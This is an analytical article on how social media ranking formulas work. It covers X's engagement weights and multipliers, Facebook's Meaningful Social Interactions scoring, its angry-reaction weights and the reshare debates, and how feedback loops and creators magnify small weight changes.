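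X's code also contains an optional multiplier of 0.00001 for strangers' posts in the feeds of brand-new users, but X has it switched off. A multiplier that small would effectively make those posts ineligible.

A bonus on one weight adds most to the scores of posts that are likely to get that kind of reaction. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X began favouring posts from people who follow each other in July 2026. With the bonus of 15 on the reply weight, a mutual's post with a 0.2% chance of a reply gains 0.03, and one with a 4% chance gains 0.60. A multiplier would have raised both scores by the same percentage, whatever kind of reaction the model predicted.

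That same week, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026), X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from outside users' networks. Users who saw more posts from friends in mid-July would have had trouble telling which of the two changes caused this.

### Multiplying a negative score

A multiplier below 1 lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. If predicted mutes and reports outweigh everything else, a post might score −0.40. A 0.75 multiplier on posts from strangers would raise that to −0.30, so a stranger's post would rank above an equally unwelcome post from an account the user follows.

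X prevents this by making every total positive before it applies the multipliers. The code that Mintlify quotes does it as follows:

$$
s' =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{s+N}{W}\,c & \text{if } s < 0 \\[2mm]
s + c & \text{if } s \ge 0
\end{cases}
$$

Here *c* is a constant offset. Judging by their names in the code, *N* is the combined size of the negative weights and *W* is the combined size of all the weights, about 367 and 411 with August's numbers. The total *s* can't fall below −*N*, so *s* + *N* is never negative. The first line therefore always gives a value between 0 and about 0.89*c*, while the second gives at least *c*.

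If *c* were 0.001, the total of −0.40 would become about 0.00089. Multiplying that by 0.75 gives 0.00067, which is lower, as X intends. Posts with negative totals keep their order relative to each other and all start below the other posts. The later multipliers can still push a post with a barely positive total below one with a negative total, but both would be so close to the bottom that few users would notice.

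### Facebook's unbounded scores

Very high scores cause a different problem. The Washington Post reported in October 2021, from the documents Haugen leaked, that Facebook had set no upper limit on a post's score. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but some reached a billion. Facebook demoted suspect posts by taking off a percentage, which could leave the highest-scoring ones on top:

| | Typical post | Extreme post |
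|---|---|---|
| Original score | 300 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Score after a 90% demotion | 30 | 100,000,000 |

Even after the demotion, the extreme post scores more than 300,000 times as much as a typical post that Facebook did not demote. Facebook would have had to cut the extreme post's score by 99.99997% to reduce it to a score of 300. The same demotion would rank an ordinary post so low that few people would see or share it.

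Weighted probabilities alone would not normally produce such a range. X's positive weights in August add up to about 43, so no post could score higher than that before counting viewing time and the bonus for mutual follows. A score of a billion suggests that the calculation included something without an upper limit, such as raw counts, or several large multipliers applied together.

Capping scores before the demotion would solve the problem. With a cap of 1,000 points, the extreme post would fall to 100 after a 90% demotion and rank below the typical one. The drawback is that all posts scoring above the cap would tie, however much their popularity differed.

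### The boost to Elon Musk's posts

In February 2023 Twitter engineers multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 and let them bypass filters, according to Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton in the newsletter Platformer. They reported that Musk was angry because President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had drawn about 29 million views and his own about 9 million. After the change, many users found their feeds full of Musk's posts. Twitter later reduced the factor.

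With a multiplier of 1,000, the predictions hardly matter. A post with a score of 0.0002, normally far too low to rank well, would rise to 0.2 and rank above post B from the earlier example.

Musk blamed his low reach on technical faults. One, he wrote, was that the algorithm counted how many people had blocked an account, not the number of blocks relative to its followers. If so, the rule was unfair to large accounts. At a rate of one block per 1,000 followers, an account with 10,000 followers would have ten blocks and one with 100 million would have 100,000. But correcting the rule would have helped every large account, while a special factor for Musk helped only him.

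The code that Twitter released in March 2023 had a label for Elon Musk's posts, but Twitter's engineers said they used it only to track statistics. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says earlier versions of the code "directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts", but the label is weaker evidence of this than his wording suggests. The evidence for the factor of 1,000 is Platformer's reporting.

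### Watch time and video length

Counting seconds avoids the jump that comes with a minimum viewing time, but it introduces a bias, because nobody can watch a 15-second clip for 40 seconds without replaying it. Two invented videos illustrate the problem:

| | 15-second clip | Five-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Average time watched | 14 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Share of the video watched | 93% | 13% |

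A platform that ranks by seconds watched would put the long video first, although most people gave up on it early. At X's August weight of 0.004 per second, the 26-second difference gives the long video an extra 0.104, more than twice the most that a video quality view can add. Ranking by the share watched would favour the clip, and very short clips in general. Twitter's 2023 rule also favoured the clip, because it counted a view once the user had watched half of the video, which took 7.5 seconds for the clip and two and a half minutes for the long video.

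In 2022, Ruohan Zhan and other researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, published a way to correct for video length in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*. They group videos of similar length and convert each viewing time into its percentile within the group. Thirty seconds might be longer than 70% of viewing times among 40-second clips but only 20% among ten-minute videos. The model learns to predict the percentile, and the system then converts it back into seconds using the group's distribution of viewing times.

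This keeps the model from treating a video's length as a sign of the user's interest. Long videos still have an advantage if the platform then ranks by predicted seconds, because a middling percentile among long videos can mean more seconds than a high percentile among short ones. The groups also reintroduce cutoffs. If one group ends at 60 seconds, 30 seconds of viewing can fall in a different percentile for a 59-second clip than for a 61-second one.

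When someone watches a clip to the end, the platform also can't tell how much longer they would have stayed. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) treats the watch time of a finished video as a minimum and estimates how long the user would have watched if the video had not ended. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) compares watch time with what is usual for similar users as well as for similar videos, so 30 seconds counts for more from someone who normally swipes away after five.

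X's October 2026 changes combine measures with opposite biases. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes a retrieval model meant to find posts people read to the end, alongside the model that better predicts viewing time. Viewing time favors long posts, while being read to the end favors short ones. Outsiders can't tell which bias will dominate without knowing how much influence each model has.

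### Bunching at cutoffs

Creators who know a cutoff have a reason to land just past it. The clearest examples come from payment. Until July 2020, YouTube allowed creators to place advertisements in the middle of a video only if it lasted at least ten minutes, and many stretched their videos to just over that length. The economist Anna Kerkhof built her study *Advertising and Content Differentiation* around the rule, since a channel whose videos ran a little short could gain extra advertising breaks by adding a minute or two. These cutoffs govern different things:

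| Cutoff | What it governs |
|---|---|
| YouTube: ten minutes, then eight from July 2020 | Payment, through advertisements in mid-video |
| TikTok: more than one minute | Payment, through its Creator Rewards Program |
| Facebook: three seconds watched | The view count it reports |
| X: more than ten seconds | Ranking, through the video-view weight |

There is much less evidence of bunching at a ranking cutoff. X's ten-second minimum became widely known only in August 2026, when *X published the real rules of reach* warned creators that six-second clips were not getting the video signal. This is advice from a marketing firm and doesn't show that anyone followed it. Counting clips of eight to twelve seconds before and after the release would be a simple test. The incentive is also weaker on X, where passing the cutoff adds at most 0.05 to a score, than on YouTube, where it could bring in money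 directly.

### The engineering case for cutoffs

Engineers have good reasons to use cutoffs despite the jumps. The first is that cutoffs save computation. Twitter said its pipeline ran about five billion times a day in 2023, and the software vendor PostEverywhere says it considered about 1,500 posts each time. That is 7.5 trillion evaluations a day. Checking a post's age takes one comparison of two numbers, while scoring it takes a run of a neural network. If an age limit removes a tenth of the candidates first, the network has 750 billion fewer posts to score each day. The 1,000-follower limit in X's spam check also saves computation, by concentrating the check on conversations that many people will see.

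Cutoffs also discourage some ways of gaming the ranking. Without a minimum length, a creator could post a two-second clip that almost everyone watches to the end and get credit for completed views. According to Mintlify, X's rule is meant to prevent this. A creator can still pad the clip to 10.1 seconds, but must then hold viewers' attention for longer.

Enforcement often needs a definite cutoff too. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and moderators can apply "more than 48 hours old" the same way every time. Staff can also record which rule a post broke and tell its author.

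The case for a cutoff is weaker where a gradual rule would serve the same purpose. X could let the video-view weight rise steadily from 0 at five seconds to 0.05 at fifteen. The 9.9-second and 10.1-second clips would then score 0.0647 and 0.0653, instead of 0.050 and 0.080. Staff would need to choose two numbers instead of one, and creators would still gain a little from each extra second within that range.

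## Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions formula

In 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before. They also wrote fewer original posts, continuing a years-long decline. In a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz describe the fear inside the company that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Facebook responded with Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), a composite metric that assigns points to each kind of interaction, and rebuilt its News Feed around it at the start of 2018.

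Facebook chose this fix without knowing for certain what had caused the decline. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied it and "never really figured out why metrics declined". Their best guess was that video and other professionally made content was partly responsible.

In public, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a different reason. He cited research finding that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. An employee in an internal training video gave both reasons, citing an "ethical duty" and saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The two motives are compatible but call for different measures of success, and well-being is much harder to measure than comments, which Facebook could count every day.

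In October 2023, Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab gave the public access to FBarchive, a searchable collection of more than 800 of the documents that Haugen leaked, according to The Journalist's Resource.

### Choosing the points in a month

In November 2017, Facebook decided to make meaningful interactions the goal of the News Feed, and it wanted a formula by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an October 2021 CNN Business report by Metz, quotes an internal note from 21 December 2017 whose writers asked how research could determine the weight of a like relative to a comment "in a little over one month".

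Facebook used experiments and surveys, asking more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that people cared more about whom they interacted with than the type of interaction. Many also put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

In the experiments, some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Facebook used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. This is good evidence of what encourages people to post, but it doesn't show whether people reading a comment thread are glad they saw it. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the note mentions no survey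 about the content of posts or comments.

The scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as love or angry | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two newspaper accounts differ on the points for an RSVP. Metz reports 15, citing the December note, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for an RSVP and 5 for a reply to an invitation. The reporters may have seen different versions of the scale.

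Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on the relationship between the two people. Metz reports a factor of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

A company spokeswoman told Metz that before the launch Facebook ran three tests on some of its users, each with a different strength of the scale. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought a change of this size needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". Three tests could show whether a stronger or weaker version of MSI raised engagement, but could hardly have shown whether 30 was a better value for a comment than 20.

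### How comments dominate a post's score

Suppose a post receives 126 interactions, all from the author's friends, and that interactions between friends count in full:

| Interaction | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Reactions | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Reshares without text | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Significant comments | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| All | 126 | | 530 |

The comments make up less than a tenth of the interactions but account for 68% of the points. Four more comments would add more points than a hundred more likes.

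The relationship factors reduce this effect only a little. If strangers had written the 12 comments, each would still earn 9 points, as many as nine likes from friends. A public argument with 40 comments between strangers would earn 360 points, the same as the 12 comments from friends. Facebook's survey found that the person matters more than the type of interaction, but in the reported numbers the type can change the points thirtyfold and the relationship only about threefold.

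The scale also assigned points regardless of what a comment said. To count as significant, a comment needed at least five unique tokens, which are roughly words. "This is a lie and you know it" and "Congratulations to you both, what wonderful news" would both qualify for 30 points, while "Happy birthday, Anna" would be too short.

These point values come from the metric. If the ranking formula used the same proportions, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a significant comment would offset a 30-percentage-point drop in the chance of a like. By comparison, under X's August 2026 weights, a reply is worth ten likes.

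### What changed after the launch

At first, MSI did much of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal research note from November 2019 that Metz quotes, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue.

Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the 2019 note lists time spent looking at News Feeds among the gains. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, for example on its separate video pages. Otherwise, the drop in time spent was smaller than Zuckerberg expected, or didn't last.

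The benefits also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and the 2019 note suggested that recommending more video could make up the loss. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019, about a year after Facebook introduced MSI, the ranking team concluded that optimising for it no longer increased the number of visits, and that better ranking of public content would do more.

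Users' opinions were less favourable than the activity figures. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users felt that their feeds had got worse. But according to an internal memo, users got more trustworthy and more meaningful content from close connections than from distant acquaintances. The surveys are weaker evidence about MSI than the August tests, because opinions of Facebook could have fallen that year for other reasons, and Hagey and Horwitz don't mention a comparison group.

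### The weight of an angry reaction

Facebook added five reactions to the like button in February 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking counted each of them as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so suggests the post made a stronger impression (Nieman Lab, 2021, summarising a Washington Post investigation).

Before MSI launched, an employee asked on an internal message board whether the formula would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, the employee wrote, while one about a political figure punching another would draw angry reactions and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible, and that the company was already working to avoid promoting engagement bait (posts designed to provoke reactions). Nobody in the exchange had data at that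 point to test the employee's prediction.

In April 2019, an employee reported collecting signs that political figures were exploiting angry reactions, though he and his colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence yet. A study that November found that angry, haha and wow reactions were more common on several kinds of harmful content than on other civic and health posts. These included low-quality civic news, civic misinformation and anti-vaccine posts.

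This correlation shows that a bonus for these reactions would tend to rank harmful posts higher, since those posts attract more such reactions, but it doesn't measure how many more people saw the posts because of the bonus.

Staff also questioned what the reactions meant. In December 2019, an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar take a haha on a serious post as an insult. A single worldwide weight for haha cannot suit both amusement and mockery. That same month, another researcher noted that Zuckerberg had once suggested the angry face in response to a request for a dislike button. A user who followed that suggestion would have made Facebook more likely to show her the kind of posts she disliked.

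Facebook lowered the weights in steps:

| Period | Angry | Haha, wow, sad | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of MSI | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Approved September 2020 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Metz gives the 1.5 weight only for the angry reaction. The table applies it to the other reactions too because staff decided in January 2020 to lower the reaction weights but keep them equal. A researcher explained at the time that staff were wary of "imposing judgement on different emotions' values". Setting equal weights was also a judgement, because it treated anger and love as equally good reasons to show someone a post.

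By July 2020, an internal report had strengthened the evidence against equal weights. It found that the more haha reactions a civic post received, the less likely its viewers were to think it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Haha was also the most common reaction to civic posts.

Research supported a lower weight for angry, but public relations concerns also helped Facebook settle on zero. Metz quotes a proposal of 31 July 2020 whose writers had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable".

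In September, Facebook approved the final values and planned to introduce them around 1 October. The care reaction, added that April, got the same weight as love. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* instead lists love and sad among the reactions that kept a raised weight.

Two invented posts show how much each cut to the angry reaction's weight mattered. An agreeable post with 200 likes scores 200. A divisive post with 60 likes and 60 angry reactions scores 360 at an angry weight of 5 and 300 at 4, so it still ranks higher after the first cut. It scores 150 at 1.5 and 60 at zero, both below the agreeable post. The order flips at a weight of about 2.3.

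A significant comment from a friend counts as much as 30 likes. If the divisive post also gets ten of these comments, it gains 300 points and scores 360, even with an angry weight of zero. Angry readers therefore still promote a post when they comment on it.

### What Facebook measured after the cut

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before, according to the company's data scientists. Nieman Lab, which relays these findings, gives no percentages and doesn't describe the comparison behind them.

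The findings support the employee's 2017 warning, but Facebook made other changes in the same update, including changing the weights of the other reactions and no longer counting deleted or single-character comments. Some of the improvement may be due to these changes, unless the data scientists tested the angry weight separately. The last step also lowered the angry weight from 1.5 to 0, so its effect doesn't show how much harm the original weight of 5 had done.

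Such a small weight could affect misinformation without affecting activity because most posts attract almost no angry reactions and a few attract a great many. Removing the term would lower the scores of those few and leave most others nearly unchanged, much as X's penalty for reports does. Nieman Lab's conclusion that "there wasn't a trade-off after all" is fair for the angry reaction, but it doesn't extend to comments, which accounted for far more points.

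The press coverage drew objections. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the Post focused on anger even though all five new reactions had the same weight. Reason quoted a commenter who argued that rarer reactions deserve more weight because they are a stronger signal. Both points count against the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger, but they don't answer the staff's concern, because a user may react strongly to a post without wanting more like it.

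### The downstream component

MSI ranking also rewarded posts for reactions from people other than the user. A component called "downstream MSI" raised a post in someone's feed if Facebook's models predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In simplified form:

$$
s(u,p) = \sum_i w_i\,\hat{y}_i(u,p) + \hat{r}(u,p)\,\hat{D}(p)
$$

The sum covers the user's own predicted actions, as before. Here *r̂(u,p)* is the chance that she reshares the post, and *D̂(p)* is the points the post would be expected to earn from people further down the chain if she did.

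Suppose a friend's holiday photo scores 0.80 from the user's own predicted actions, and people don't reshare photos like it. A shocking headline scores 0.50 from the user's own predicted actions, but she has a 2% chance of resharing it, and a reshare would bring an expected 40 points from other people. The downstream term adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.80, so the headline scores 1.30 and ranks above the photo. The user sees the headline first because of what other people might do with it, even though she is more likely to respond to the photo.

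Facebook's surveys gave little support for rewarding reshares so heavily, since many people put a low value on having their own posts reshared. Hagey and Horwitz also quote company researchers who found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach viewers who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster, arguing that harmful posts could go viral before the company caught them.

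Staff later focused on the downstream component. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. An employee wrote in an internal post that experiments that removed models favouring viral content had also improved the company's measures of hate. These tests are the strongest evidence in the case, because staff changed the component and measured the results. The published accounts give the direction of the effect but not its size.

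### The dispute over extending the removal

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on false and divisive content, briefed Zuckerberg on the team's proposals for going further. One was to extend the removal of the downstream boost beyond civic and health posts and the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes.

Stepanov reported afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't think Facebook could "go broad" with it. She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Her memo is a second-hand account, but she wrote it for colleagues who had to act on it.

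The condition was hard to meet. MSI counts comments and reshares, and the downstream component was meant to increase them, so removing it would almost certainly lower MSI even if users were better off. How hard the condition was to meet depended on how large a loss Zuckerberg would have considered "material", and the memo doesn't give a figure.

Facebook used a classifier to identify the civic and health posts from which it removed the downstream boost. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook post, says that the civic classifier missed much of the relevant content in many countries at risk of violence. A post about an ethnic conflict could therefore keep its boost. This was one argument for removing the boost from all posts, which would not require a classifier.

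The staff behind the post also thought a general rule would be easier to defend, because it would change how posts spread without requiring Facebook to judge individual posts. They planned a month-long experiment in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, leaving out the United States. Three test groups, together 3% of users, would each get a different change, and a control group of 1% would get none. One change would remove the downstream component for all posts. Another would slow posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares, and the third would demote reshares two or more steps from the original post.

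Facebook planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, along with MSI and the number of visits. The experiment would have addressed both sides of the dispute by showing how much harm each change prevented and how much it reduced engagement. The post announcing the plan contains no results from the experiment, but the team reported in it that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. A colleague noted that the team's linked data on reshare depth and misinformation covered only the United States, and asked whether to expect the same pattern in the other countries. A team member replied with some analysis for India and Indonesia, and said the experiment would provide more robust data.

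### Criticism from employees

Staff criticism went beyond individual weights. "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a research memo from November 2018, found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. Its author feared that some publishers would exploit this, and compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term appeal doesn't justify its long-term harm.

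The link between negative comments and clicks is also only a correlation, since upsetting news may attract both commenters and readers whatever the ranking does. To show that the comments caused the clicks, Facebook would have needed to change how much comments counted in the ranking and compare the results. The memo's argument about incentives had some outside support. BuzzFeed and several European political parties told Facebook that they felt pressure to post more divisive or negative material.

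Some employees doubted whether ranking itself was good for users. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" Its author accepted that people use Facebook less wherever it turns ranking off, but argued that ranking also leaves little downside to befriending people one doesn't care about, because their posts rarely appear. The author argued that people then share fewer personal things, while bad content spreads further across the larger networks. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

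That disagreement is a reason to treat all the documents with care. Platformer relayed a former Facebook integrity worker's concern about how reporters were using posts from Workplace, the company's internal network, and admitted that its own coverage had been naive about them. Any employee could write such a post, so the experiment results and Stepanov's memo are better evidence of what Facebook knew and decided than a worried comment is.

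Journalists also drew conclusions that went further than the documents. In a passage that Nieman Lab quotes, the Washington Post wrote that Facebook had "systematically amped up some of the worst of its platform" for three years. The formula and the 2019 correlations make it likely that Facebook amplified harmful content, but researchers could establish how much more of it people saw only by comparing the feed with one that lacked the bonus over the same years. The Journal's headline claim that Facebook "got angrier" after 2018 needs the same comparison, because politics in many countries was becoming more hostile at the time.

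### Facebook's reply

Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. These signals were not new, but the effect of a weighted sum depends on the relative weights. She also said that the company continually refined the formula in response to research and users' feedback. The successive cuts to the reaction weights support this, though they took almost three years.

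Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team to deal with this. His point is reasonable, since creators would chase any measure that replaced comments, but it doesn't explain why the company hesitated to adopt a fix that the same team had proposed.

Another spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Staff had argued more narrowly in their memos that the feed rewarded divisive posts, which could be true even if most political division had other causes.

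Before the leak, Facebook (2021) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written answers that its evaluation of employees did "not turn on any single goal or metric". It also wrote that it would not consider a team successful if the team's change increased both engagement and problematic content. Stepanov's memo from a year earlier suggests that a large enough loss of MSI could block a change that reduced harm, whatever the other measures showed. This doesn't contradict Facebook's first statement, because the company clearly did track other things.

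In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company now thought that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The announcement came nearly a year and a half after Zuckerberg's decision on the downstream component, and it covered only political content.

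## Why a small change can have a large effect

The worked examples so far changed one number and held the posts, predictions and users fixed. On a working platform, all three respond to the change. Viewers pass posts on to other viewers, the prediction model learns from how people react to the posts they are now shown, and creators adapt to what does well. Each response can enlarge the effect of the original change, and an ordinary A/B test can miss much of that increase.

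### Spread through a network

Where users can reshare posts, each viewer may bring in others. Let *R* be the average number of further viewers that each viewer brings. One initial viewer brings *R* more, those bring *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

$$
1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}
$$

Ranking affects *R* because people are less likely to see a post further down the feed. Suppose 5% of viewers reshare a post, each reshare puts it in 100 people's feeds, and 19% of those people scroll far enough to see it. Then *R* is 0.05 × 100 × 0.19 = 0.95, and each initial viewer leads to 20 views in total, counting her own. If a change in the weights moves the post down and only 17.1% see it, *R* falls to 0.855 and the total falls to 6.9. A 10% drop in the share of people who see the post in their feeds therefore cuts its total views by about two-thirds.

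The same cut matters much less to a post that people seldom reshare:

| *R* before | Total views | *R* after a 10% cut | Total views | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.450 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.720 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 0.855 | 6.9 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 0.891 | 9.2 | 91% |

A very small percentage change in *R* changes the total by about *R*/(1 − *R*) times that percentage. This multiplier is 1 when *R* is 0.5 and 19 when *R* is 0.95.

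If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A post that catches on keeps spreading until few people are left who haven't seen it. Lowering *R* from just above 1 to just below it can therefore make a post die out near its author when it might otherwise have spread across the whole network.

Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute includes a simulation of this kind of drop. He lowered the chance that users would see a post that was in their feeds. Without a cut, the post reached most of the network. A 10% cut made little difference, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold, keeping it within the poster's immediate network.

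The simulation is a simplified model, and Narayanan writes that its specific numbers are not important. Chance also plays a large part in such models. When he ran another simulation twice with the same network and resharing probabilities, the post reached far more people in one run than in the other. The formula is also a simplification because it treats *R* as constant. Friends' audiences overlap, so as a post spreads, it increasingly reaches people who have already seen it.

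Few posts are near the threshold. In one large dataset that Narayanan cites, fewer than 1 in 100,000 tweets got 1,000 retweets. But widely seen posts take up much of people's attention. On TikTok, the top 20% of an account's videos get 76% of its views. A change in the weights could therefore barely affect the typical post and still change much of what people see.

Small advantages can also compound without resharing, if the system shows a post to more people each time it does well. Narayanan suggests that a post 10% more engaging than another might get a hundred times the reach. That is possible, but at 10% per round it would take about 48 rounds, and many posts will be too old to recommend by then.

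### Retraining on the feed's own results

A prediction model learns from what users did with the posts they saw, and the previous weights partly determined which posts they saw. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes a cycle in which each new model starts from the previous one and adds the data collected since. If the old weights kept a kind of post out of someone's feed, the new model has little data on how that person would react to it.

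The two invented posts from the earlier example show how this can make a temporary change last. The user has a 10% chance of liking posts similar to A and a 0.5% chance of replying to them. For posts similar to B, the chances are 4% and 2%. This time, the model has rarely shown her posts similar to B and wrongly estimates the chance of a reply at 1%. A like has a weight of 0.5, and the example leaves out all actions other than likes and replies.

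| Week | Reply weight | Predicted chance of a reply to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 7 | 1% | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 5 | 2% | 0.075 | 0.120 |

In week 1 post A ranks first, so the model gets no new data about B. In week 2 staff raise the reply weight to 7, which puts posts like B at the top. The user replies to 2% of them, and the model corrects its estimate. Staff then restore the old weight, but B still ranks first by a wide margin because the model keeps the corrected estimate.

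The model has become more accurate here, so retraining isn't a fault in itself. Whether the user is better off depends on whether she is glad to have seen the posts she replies to, and the model has no data on that.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of such an effect. It examines a campaign to get people to put their phones down, run by a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For eight days in the spring of 2022, the platform added a small constant to the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random 10% of users, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until a user had received one of the videos. It changed at most one in 400 of a treated user's daily recommendations.

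Use of the app during those hours rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use rose by 2.18%. The effect on total use lasted about six weeks after the boost ended, and night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. The boost also had a lasting effect on the mix of recommended videos. For example, the share of games rose by almost 4% relative to the control group, while the share of books fell by more than 2%. Luo and colleagues think that users' reactions to the reminders revealed an interest in celebrity and related content that the system had underestimated, and that the system then recommended more of that content.

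Random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers could not look inside the model, so they inferred what it had learned from its recommendations. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking system doesn't select, did not change, and the categories that gained most tended to be ones that celebrity fans already watched. Both findings support the researchers' explanation, but games gained more than celebrity entertainment itself, which counts against it. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, so the averages imply that one short clip nearly doubled night use among the people who saw it because of the boost. That effect is surprisingly large for any mechanism and needs replication.

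Retraining may also change how attention is distributed across a platform. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated online shopping and found that the feedback loop broadened what each person bought but, with most kinds of recommender, concentrated total purchases on fewer items. Shoppers and feed users may behave differently, so this is only weak evidence about social media.

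### Adaptation by creators

Creators can respond to a formula without knowing what it is. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the video app Kwai, creators who received more likes and comments were more likely to post again. Watch time doesn't encourage them in this way because they can't see it. If a platform raises the weight of comments, people whose posts provoke comments get more comments and may post more as a result, even if nobody is trying to exploit the ranking.

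Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them. Creators tried to attract clicks, and according to Narayanan, misleading and sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous, and YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time. Under the new rule, a video nobody clicks on scores zero, and one that a viewer leaves after a minute scores one minute.

For example, a video with a lurid thumbnail might get clicks from 10% of the people who see it, who watch for 20 seconds on average, while a plainly labelled video gets clicks from 4%, who watch for five minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the lurid video first, but ranking by expected watch time puts the plain one first, because it averages 12 seconds of viewing for each person who sees the thumbnail, compared with 2 for the lurid one. After the switch to watch time, clickbait no longer helps a video rank unless people also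 keep watching, but creators have a new reason to make videos longer.

The best-known complaints were about Facebook's MSI formula, which gave a substantial comment thirty times the points of a like. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about it. Hagey and Horwitz report that his example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble reaching an audience with its news videos and its articles about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

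Political parties described similar pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative before the change to 80% negative after it, and said it had made the shift because of the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to use them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. According to another internal document, which Milli and colleagues quote, European parties felt the change had led them to take more extreme policy positions.

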